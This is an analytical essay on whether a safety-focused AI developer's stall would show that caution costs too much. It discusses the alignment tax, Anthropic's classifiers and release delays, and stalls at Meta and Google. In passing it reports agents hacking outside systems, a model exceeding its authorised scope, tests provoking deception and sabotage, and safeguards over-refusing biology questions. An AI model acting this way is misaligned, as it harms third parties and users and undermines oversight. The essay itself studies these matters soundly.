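# A Safety Lab's Failure as Evidence That Caution Is Uncompetitive

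## The claim and what it assumes

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known, and they compete for customers, staff and capital. Several of their leaders also warn that the technology could do catastrophic harm, so each company has to decide how much time and money to spend on safety, knowing that its rivals may spend less. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety more than the others have. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders did so mainly because they felt OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough. A *safety-branded developer* is a company that the public knows for putting safety first, whether or not it is more careful than its rivals in practice.

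If such a company visibly fell behind, many people would be tempted to conclude that caution cannot compete. They would get there in four steps:

1. A safety-branded developer stalls.
2. Observers blame its caution.
3. They raise their estimate of what it costs to build AI safely.
4. They act on the new estimate. Investors put less money into careful companies, rivals copy fewer of their practices, governments ask for less, and developers promise less.

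Whether the company stalled, why it stalled, and how much building safely disadvantages a developer are questions of fact. But investors and legislators can only act on what they believe about these questions, so the inference can influence them even if they blame the wrong cause. Suppose a developer falls behind because a data centre opens a year late. If investors blame the lag on an oversized safety team, the next careful start-up will still have trouble raising money.

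Anthropic has more or less invited people to judge caution by how well the company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company set out to show that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". A year earlier, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he had credited its commercial success to that care, arguing that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that avoiding disaster takes the same kind of model. Inferring from Anthropic's success that caution is competitive has the same weakness as inferring from a safety lab's failure that it isn't, since a company can grow or fail for reasons that have little to do with its caution. But someone who accepted the first inference while Anthropic was growing will find it awkward to reject the second if the company later fails.

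### The alignment tax

The cost in the third step is called the *alignment tax*, or safety tax. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the idea in a 2019 talk at the EA Global conference, where he separated making AI systems aligned (roughly, getting them to try to do what people want) from making them competent and from coping with their effects on the world. He applied the tax only to alignment. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit him with the term and define it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Arguments about competition need a somewhat wider definition that includes the extra cost, delay or lost performance from building an AI system safely.

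Jensen and colleagues also give the idea a mathematical form. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power used for performance and for safety, $p$ is the level of performance, and $s$ is safety, which in the model's base case means the probability that the developer does not cause a disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each task, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the results improve with more computing power. The most important term is $\theta$. When it is positive, safety gets harder to achieve as the system gets more capable. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, for example, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of computing power yields, so the developer needs four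 times as much computing power to restore the original level of safety. When $\theta$ is zero or negative, this penalty disappears and the tax is small or nonexistent. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a possible case, since few people would buy a car that performed well but crashed often.

Nobody has measured $\theta$ for frontier AI, and the developers' own statements suggest different values. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time (although their failures can be worse). This implies that the tax is low. Yet Amodei has also said, in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic gave up revenue and parts of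 its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. These statements could both be true, since a model that does what its users ask is easier to sell, while a finished model that the company holds back earns nothing until its release. The tax therefore differs from one precaution to the next, and an outsider looking at a stalled company would see only the total, mixed with the effects of everything else that went wrong.

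### Costs of going alone and costs that everyone bears

Some of the tax exists only because rivals do not bear it. A baker who closes on Sundays loses that day's trade to the baker across the street. If the town then requires every bakery to close on Sundays, most people buy their bread on Saturday instead, and she gets most of that trade back. She still loses the sales of pastries that people would have bought only on a Sunday walk. The sales she got back had been a *unilateral cost*, one that hurts a business only because its rivals do not bear it. The lost pastry sales are a *shared cost*, which remains when everyone follows the same rule.

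The model of Jensen and colleagues can give rough figures for the difference between one developer being careful alone and all of them being careful. In the model, each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance. Suppose two equally productive developers have the same computing power, and performance grows with its square root. The careful one spends half of its computing power on safety and the other spends a tenth. The careful developer's chance of winning is then about 43%, against 50% if they had spent alike. If a rule makes both spend half, each again has a 50% chance. This removes the disadvantage of being careful alone, but both developers share a loss of performance, since their systems perform about a quarter worse than they would with a tenth spent on safety. These figures are only an illustration, and Jensen and colleagues stress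 how much the results depend on the parameters.

A developer that stalls while its rivals carry on suffers both from the delay and from losing ground to them. Its failure is therefore a poor guide to the effects of common rules, which would bind its rivals too. Anthropic itself has cited the disadvantage of acting alone. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Fortune (2026) recalled in June. His remark doesn't show what he would think of a pause that bound every developer.

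### How a stall would show

A *stall* is a visible, lasting loss of position against rivals in model capability, releases, revenue growth or funding.

Capability here means how a developer's best model ranks against its rivals' best models on the same tests. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (September 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as the makers of the most capable systems. A developer that lost such a position over several generations of models would have stalled, but losing it for a month means little because the lead changes with new releases. Gaps between releases are easier to observe than rank but harder to interpret, since a company may lengthen them on purpose. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay would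 count as part of a stall only if the company then failed to catch up.

Anthropic's revenue growth probably follows the capability of its models closely. Annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Amodei told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of the company's revenue came from businesses that use its models through an API, often inside their own products. These customers buy the model more than the brand, and some of them can switch if a better model appears elsewhere.

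Funding terms show how much money investors will provide and at what valuation. Changes in these terms matter more here than their level. Vox reported that by July 2023 Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion in total, compared with more than $11 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic was much smaller, but it had not stalled, because it had never held a position it could lose.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic has not stalled on any of these measures. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic who wants Amodei to have less power, wrote in September that the company was winning the AI race and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, largely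 with the help of AI. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, and although Nolan reported that its market value soon slipped from about $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion, a bad week or two on the stock market is not a lasting loss of position. The full scenario, in which a safety-branded developer stalls and the world draws a lesson from it, is hypothetical, so anyone judging it has to work from partial cases, earlier industries, experiments and models.

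### Safety as a brand and safety as a practice

The inference is about caution, but investors and legislators mostly know a company by its reputation for caution. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that ran in the Los Angeles Times, experts said that public calls for care may strengthen the companies' political influence and their appeal to investors. A company could gain those advantages without being especially careful, and it could also take costly precautions that few outsiders hear about.

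The public evidence on Anthropic's practice is mixed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute ranked the company first in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, with a score of 2.66, a C+, and the lead in five of six domains, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI got a C. Both got a D+ on existential safety, meaning preparation for the most extreme risks, as eWeek noted in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The reviewers looked at policies, governance, risk management and disclosure. These are reasonable things to grade, but they do not show how much speed or revenue a company gave up.

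Amodei has offered more direct evidence, a list of choices that hurt the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compares it with a contrary list by Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company over a draft bill it circulated in Congress. Amodei's items include very strict filtering of biological content, a delay to the Mythos model, a clash with the US Department of War and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of that power to speed up AI research, the dropped commitment to pause, and the bill itself, which would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list hurt the company, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced its hand. This matters for any later accounting, because losses from a precaution the company would have had to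 take anyway can hardly be attributed to its own caution.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic", which says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Their central charge is that Anthropic is racing to be first to achieve recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026) adds the charge that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors,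 employees and the public while backing away from earlier commitments.

According to Mint, the signatories include both advocates of slower development and supporters of faster progress, among them a co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The physicist Max Tegmark also signed. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first, though a company can rank first and still score poorly. Another critic, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to eWeek, he did not believe that Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, but feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into taking greater risks.

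Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei has repeatedly defended the company by arguing that a safety-focused company at the frontier raises standards across the industry, and a spokesperson restated this to Nolan in November. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". As one example of how it works, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", and he objects that its pursuit of more powerful systems also leads the others to pursue them. If rivals copy Anthropic because it wins recruits and customers, they have less reason to copy it once it stops winning them, so a stall would do more damage to Anthropic than to an ordinary company.

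Anthropic's failure would test caution only if the company had been cautious, and more cautious than the rivals that overtook it. If the signatories are right about its practice, Anthropic has borne little of the alignment tax, and its decline would be almost no evidence of how high the tax is. If Anthropic is right, a careful company would have declined, though many other causes might still explain why. The grades of C+ and C suggest a third possibility, that the leading developers differ in caution, but too little to explain a large gap in their fortunes. Observers who know the company mainly as "the safety lab" are unlikely to make these distinctions. Its present critics would be well placed to argue that the failure did not test caution, because they said before any stall that the company was not safe. Anthropic would find that argument much harder to use after years of insisting on its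 own caution.

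## What caution costs a developer

The alignment tax takes several forms. A developer uses computing power for safeguards, refuses some harmless requests, trains and releases models later than it could, moves staff from improving models to securing them, and turns some customers away. Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic, which has reported precise measurements of the first two but described the rest much more vaguely.

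### Safeguards and wrongly refused requests

One of Anthropic's core defences against misuse is the *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous material, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) reported that the company's first system of this kind added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

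A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a method that needs much less computing power in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A model computes a large set of internal numbers while it writes an answer, and a *linear probe* can check these for signs of danger by taking a weighted sum. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), against 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. They therefore ran the probe on every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. The new system needs 3.5% of the extra computing power that the old one did. If the old one added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

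Refusals probably fell by less than Anthropic suggests. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic compares this with the earlier 0.38% and reports a drop of 87%, but the two figures come from different samples. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older type, it refused 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third. The saving in computing power is more impressive. The running cost of this one precaution almost disappeared within a year, even as the system became harder to break. Testers found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from 0.019.

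The disadvantage of caution grew again with a more capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its assessments suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked questions go to a weaker model instead. Heloir Yan reports in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, by Anthropic's account, its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. He points out that a session can be a single question or an eight-hour job that the model does alone, and a long job has many more chances to trigger a safeguard. Some of these interruptions have little to do with safety. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards also cover frontier model development, which Anthropic does not want its rivals to do with Fable. A company with no interest in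 safety might impose the same restriction.

Independent testers ran into the safeguards too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% once the safeguards intervened, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself and 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to the older Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. Logan Kelly of the software vendor Waxell makes a cleaner comparison, because he holds the model fixed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% with its public safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for trusted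 users, scores 60.9%.

On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that cut the biology diversions by about 85% in its own tests. But it conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, which it calls AI's greatest opportunity to do good. Amodei says rivals sometimes use this limitation as a selling point against Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. Outsiders can't easily estimate these lost sales, or those from Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled companies, because nobody knows how much these customers would have bought.

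According to Anthropic, the alternative to blocking biology so broadly was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Mowshowitz argues that users who got the weaker model 5% of the time would, in practice, otherwise have had it all of the time. A developer can often choose between refusing more requests and releasing later, so a high refusal rate may be what allowed a model to be released sooner.

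### The delays of 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote on 21 October, in the post that Constantin reported. He did not say how much revenue the company had lost, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

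Safety may not explain all four months. In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was covering for a shortage of computing power to serve the model to the public. It offered no evidence, but the suspicion is reasonable. Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and even after the June release Mowshowitz warned readers that Fable 5 might drop out of subscription plans if demand was too high. If Anthropic could not have served everyone in February, it would have lost part of the four months anyway.

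OpenAI's delays followed an accident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after further incidents, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model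 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By 26 November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*, so a successor was out within about eight weeks of the planned date. If better precautions would have prevented the July attack, the August pause resulted from too little caution, though an observer counting delays might attribute all of them to caution.

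Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said such setbacks result in "costly delays", Scripps News reported.

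The company is reassigning staff as well as delaying pretraining. Over the preceding months it had transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and it was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These employees would otherwise have been making its models more capable or cheaper to run. The transfers probably set back development less while pretraining is on hold than they would have in the middle of a run.

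Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Meanwhile, rivals have kept releasing models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay, pointed out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

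Some critics doubt that Anthropic has given up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus in October, and it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection is strongest against the 14-day rule, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and it has announced no outside check on its compliance.

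### What a delay is worth in capability

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", on the grounds that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, allows a rough check. The research group Epoch AI put the growth of the best score at about 15 points a year in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and its data up to September 2026 give 14. Multiplying this rate by the length of a delay shows how far the frontier would normally move in the meantime:

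$$\text{points} = \text{points per year} \times \frac{\text{weeks of delay}}{52}$$

For six weeks this gives 14 × 6/52, or about 1.6 points, at the lower rate and 1.7 at the higher.

| Delay | Length | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period before research use | 14 days | 0.5–0.6 |
| OpenAI's training pause in August | 2 weeks | 0.5–0.6 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 6 weeks | at least 1.6–1.7 |
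| Waiting period that Amodei wants in law | 60–90 days | 2.3–3.7 |
| Mythos held back from general release | about 4 months | 4.7–5.0 |

In early September 2026, the top two models on the index were 2 points apart. Six weeks of progress equals most of that gap, and four months equals more than twice the gap. These figures make Amodei's claims about lost ground plausible, but they are calculated as if each delay stopped all progress for its full length, and none did.

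Customers had to wait for Mythos, but Anthropic could keep using the model in its own research. It gave up as much as five points in what it could sell, but perhaps very little in its ability to build the next model. The 14-day rule instead restricts research without affecting sales. Researchers can still work with the previous model, so the loss is probably less than half a point. Smaller-scale research also continues during the pretraining delay, as Mynavi News reported. If that research leads to a better design, the January run could recover some of the lost weeks.

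The conversion also assumes smooth growth, whereas real models arrive in steps. Mythos scored above the previous trend, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to its size in *Claude Mythos #3*. A developer that holds back a model like that gives up more than the average rate suggests. The average may also be too low for Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, the outside evaluators found its development running about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They measured performance on well-specified tasks, not the index, but if Anthropic's growth on the index had reached twice the average rate, a six-week delay would lose it more than 3 points.

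How much a delay hurts a developer depends as much on what its rivals do as on how long the delay lasts. OpenAI's two-week pause offset part of whatever Anthropic lost over the summer, and a legal waiting period would slow all the leading developers together. Index points also don't convert neatly into revenue. A two-point gap may not drive away a customer who has built products around Claude, but it might sway one choosing a supplier for the first time.

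### What caution earns

If businesses prefer models they can control, as Amodei argues, some of this spending pays for itself. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the pressure to release new models has itself given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that leads another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery, while a third model scores the result. In these tests, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI misbehaved substantially less over the course of 2025, even as they became more capable.

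The trend is evidence against the idea that competition must make models less safe. It is weaker evidence that competition made them safer, since alignment researchers at these companies might have made the same progress without it. Rinehart himself says xAI is an exception, though it faced the same competition. He also quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcoming Petri as a metric the company can improve on step by step. Such a metric is useful, but a developer that works towards a test score can raise the score by more than it improves the model's behaviour. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability.

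Evidence about customers is thinner. Anthropic's growth does not settle whether customers reward caution, since buyers who only wanted the best coding model would have produced it too. The drop in Fable 5's benchmark scores suggests that customers also notice when safeguards make a model perform worse. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. His remark suggests that safety is not always profitable.

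Caution can also benefit a developer by preventing accidents, and OpenAI's summer is the clearest example of the damage an accident does. But despite Anthropic's reputation for safety, its models have hacked outsiders too, according to a list by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces.

Competition can be expected to reward precautions that benefit a developer's customers and to underpay for those that mostly benefit other people. A business notices when a model deletes its files or lies about having run a test, and will pay for one that doesn't. When Anthropic refuses to help with a weapon, or stops a thief from copying a model, most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Amodei says that the months during which Mythos was restricted gave many companies time to strengthen their systems before models with such hacking skills became widespread. Those companies did not have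 to buy anything from Anthropic to benefit. The most expensive choices Anthropic made in 2026, the Mythos delay, the broad block on biology and the postponed training run, were mostly precautions of this second kind.

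## Why AI developers stall

Developers also fall behind for reasons unrelated to safety. Anyone explaining a stall should check for at least eight of these reasons before blaming caution.

| Cause | What outsiders would see | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Usage limits, slow service, higher prices | Supply contracts, securities filings |
| A failed training run | A promised model that arrives late or never | Training logs, internal test scores |
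| A wrong research bet | A finished model that performs poorly for its size, then a redesign | Independent benchmarks, the next model's technical report |
| Lost staff | Departures, new managers, reorganised teams | Professional profiles, author lists of papers |
| Weak distribution | Good test scores but few users | Usage and sales figures |
| Product mistakes | Complaints and cancellations, although the model tests well | Customer retention figures, support records |
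| A rival's strong release | A model whose scores hold steady while its rank falls | Dated benchmark tables, rivals' sales |
| Government action | A sudden loss of access or contracts | Official orders, court rulings |

A failed training run and a safety delay look the same to outsiders, because both make a promised model late. Internal test scores would usually distinguish them, but outsiders seldom see those, and a company whose training run has failed may prefer to call the delay a precaution. One cause of delay can also lead to another. A developer short of computing power can run fewer experiments, which makes it more likely to choose a bad design, and researchers who argued against that design may then leave.

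A developer cannot control everything that might stall it. Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* that Anthropic warned investors about its suppliers, some of which rely on outside financing to buy chips. If they lost that financing, the computing capacity Anthropic has under contract could arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

### Stalls at Meta and Google

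Neither Meta nor Google sells itself on safety as Anthropic does, and both have stalled since early 2025.

Meta's Llama 3 models were among the best that anyone could download and run. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and briefly ranked second on a popular leaderboard. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* reports that researchers then noticed Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. The company also delayed Behemoth, the largest version, after poor internal results.

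The evidence suggests a wrong research bet, made worse by the loss of staff. Llama 4 used a new "mixture of experts" design, which sends each piece of text through only a few specialised parts of the model. Siegler quotes an account in which people familiar with the matter said the design disappointed some developers, who had wanted a better Llama 3. TBPN Digest (2025), a podcast summary and a weak source, attributes Behemoth's problems to choices about this routing and about how the model relates words to one another. It also reports that 11 of the 14 researchers on the Llama team had left.

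Meta had plenty of money, but its recovery still took about a year. It spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new laboratory (The Next Web, *Meta's Muse Spark is here*, 2026). The new team finished pretraining a model called Avocado by the end of December. Meta then postponed a planned March release because the model trailed its rivals on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to a New York Times report cited by Understanding AI (2026). Muse Spark came out on 8 April. Meta claimed that Muse Spark needed less than a tenth of the computing power of an earlier Llama 4 model to reach the same capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. If so, the old design had wasted a lot of computing power. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Muse Spark still lagged two freely available Chinese models on most benchmarks.

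Google's stall was shorter. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, but Google never released it. By early September, the company's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded candidate versions because they improved too little on Flash, its smaller and cheaper line. Flash models also need less computing power to modify, so several teams can test changes at once. Computing power was scarce and customers were asking for Flash, so Google had commercial reasons to work on it first.

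Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* says current and former employees gave Bloomberg a more organisational explanation, describing a complex structure with many layers of stakeholders and overlapping coding projects. An attempt to improve the model's coding with new training data also disappointed. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that several leaders of the Gemini project left during these months and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, stepped aside.

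Google delayed its chatbot in 2022 partly out of caution, but these accounts contain no claim that safety work caused the loss of 3.5 Pro. Safety work could still have contributed, since some of those stakeholders may have been safety reviewers. On 30 September Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, and offered it first to selected cybersecurity partners. It opened access to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October. Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index at 60% of the cost per task, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

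SemiAnalysis gives two more examples, in a line each. In its view, Microsoft wasted the early lead of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and made poor use of its access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft already sold software to a huge number of businesses, so weak distribution probably doesn't explain this. Chinese developers, by contrast, have too little computing power to reach the frontier.

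### A rough base rate

Meta and Google allow a rough estimate of how often developers stall for ordinary reasons. Consider five companies at or near the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) over the 18 months from April 2025 to September 2026. Two stalls in 7.5 company-years make a rate of about 0.27 a year. If stalls happen at random at a constant rate $r$, the chance that a given company stalls at least once in $t$ years is

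$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

On these numbers, a safety-branded developer would have about a 55% chance of stalling within three years even if its caution did not make it less competitive.

Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate gives a three-year chance between 9% and 94%. The count starts in the month Llama 4 came out, which raises the rate, and it includes Google, whose lag of about four months may be too short to call a stall. Some losses of rank are also unavoidable, because one company can move up only if another moves down.

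Meta and Google also differ from Anthropic in that both could pay for their recovery out of advertising revenue. A company that depends on selling access to its models might make the same mistake and never catch up.

### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's slowdown was much milder. In June 2026, Axios put the company ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be brief (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*). On 2 November, Anthropic published an amended S-1, the prospectus a company files before first selling shares to the public. Quarterly revenue growth had fallen to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter and 132% in the first, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*.

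| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about $1.4 billion | – |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about 47% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was reportedly 1,127% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The reported 132% growth in early 2026 implies about $2.0 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Revenue therefore grew about as fast at the end of 2025 as in the third quarter of 2026, and the faster growth in the first half of 2026 may have been the exception. Still, growth slowed in dollars too, as revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third.

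Revenue growing 47% a quarter would more than quadruple in a year, so this was not a stall. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 over 12 months, which is too long a period to show much about the summer.

In his review of the prospectus, Mowshowitz suggests several causes: customers' trouble with Fable 5's data retention, dislike of the models Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the strength of GPT-6 Astra and possibly the season. Data retention is the drawback most clearly tied to safety. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes this as mandatory. Anthropic's stated reason was "trust and safety purposes", according to WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Requires Data Retention for Safety* (2026). The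 change affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, but not consumer plans, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5*. The block on most biology questions was another safety-related drawback, at least until Anthropic narrowed it in August.

These precautions probably explain only a small part of the slowdown. If revenue had grown by 144% again, it would have reached about $28 billion, some $11 billion more than it did. The retention rule would have to have cost billions of dollars in sales to explain most of that gap, and customers who objected to it could presumably keep using Opus.

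Astra is not a safety cost to Anthropic, but it came too late in the quarter to explain much. OpenAI began rolling it out on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), four weeks before the quarter ended. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released a day before Astra, also came too late to explain much, but it did show how cheap the competition was becoming. On a coding test, Shao reports, Gemini and Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs, at an average of $2.36 per task for Gemini and $11.84 for Opus.

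Anthropic also had problems with price and capacity. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* noted that usage limits had frustrated many customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. The company named these deals as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The high price it paid strongly suggests that Anthropic was short of capacity, but doesn't prove that the shortage held back sales.

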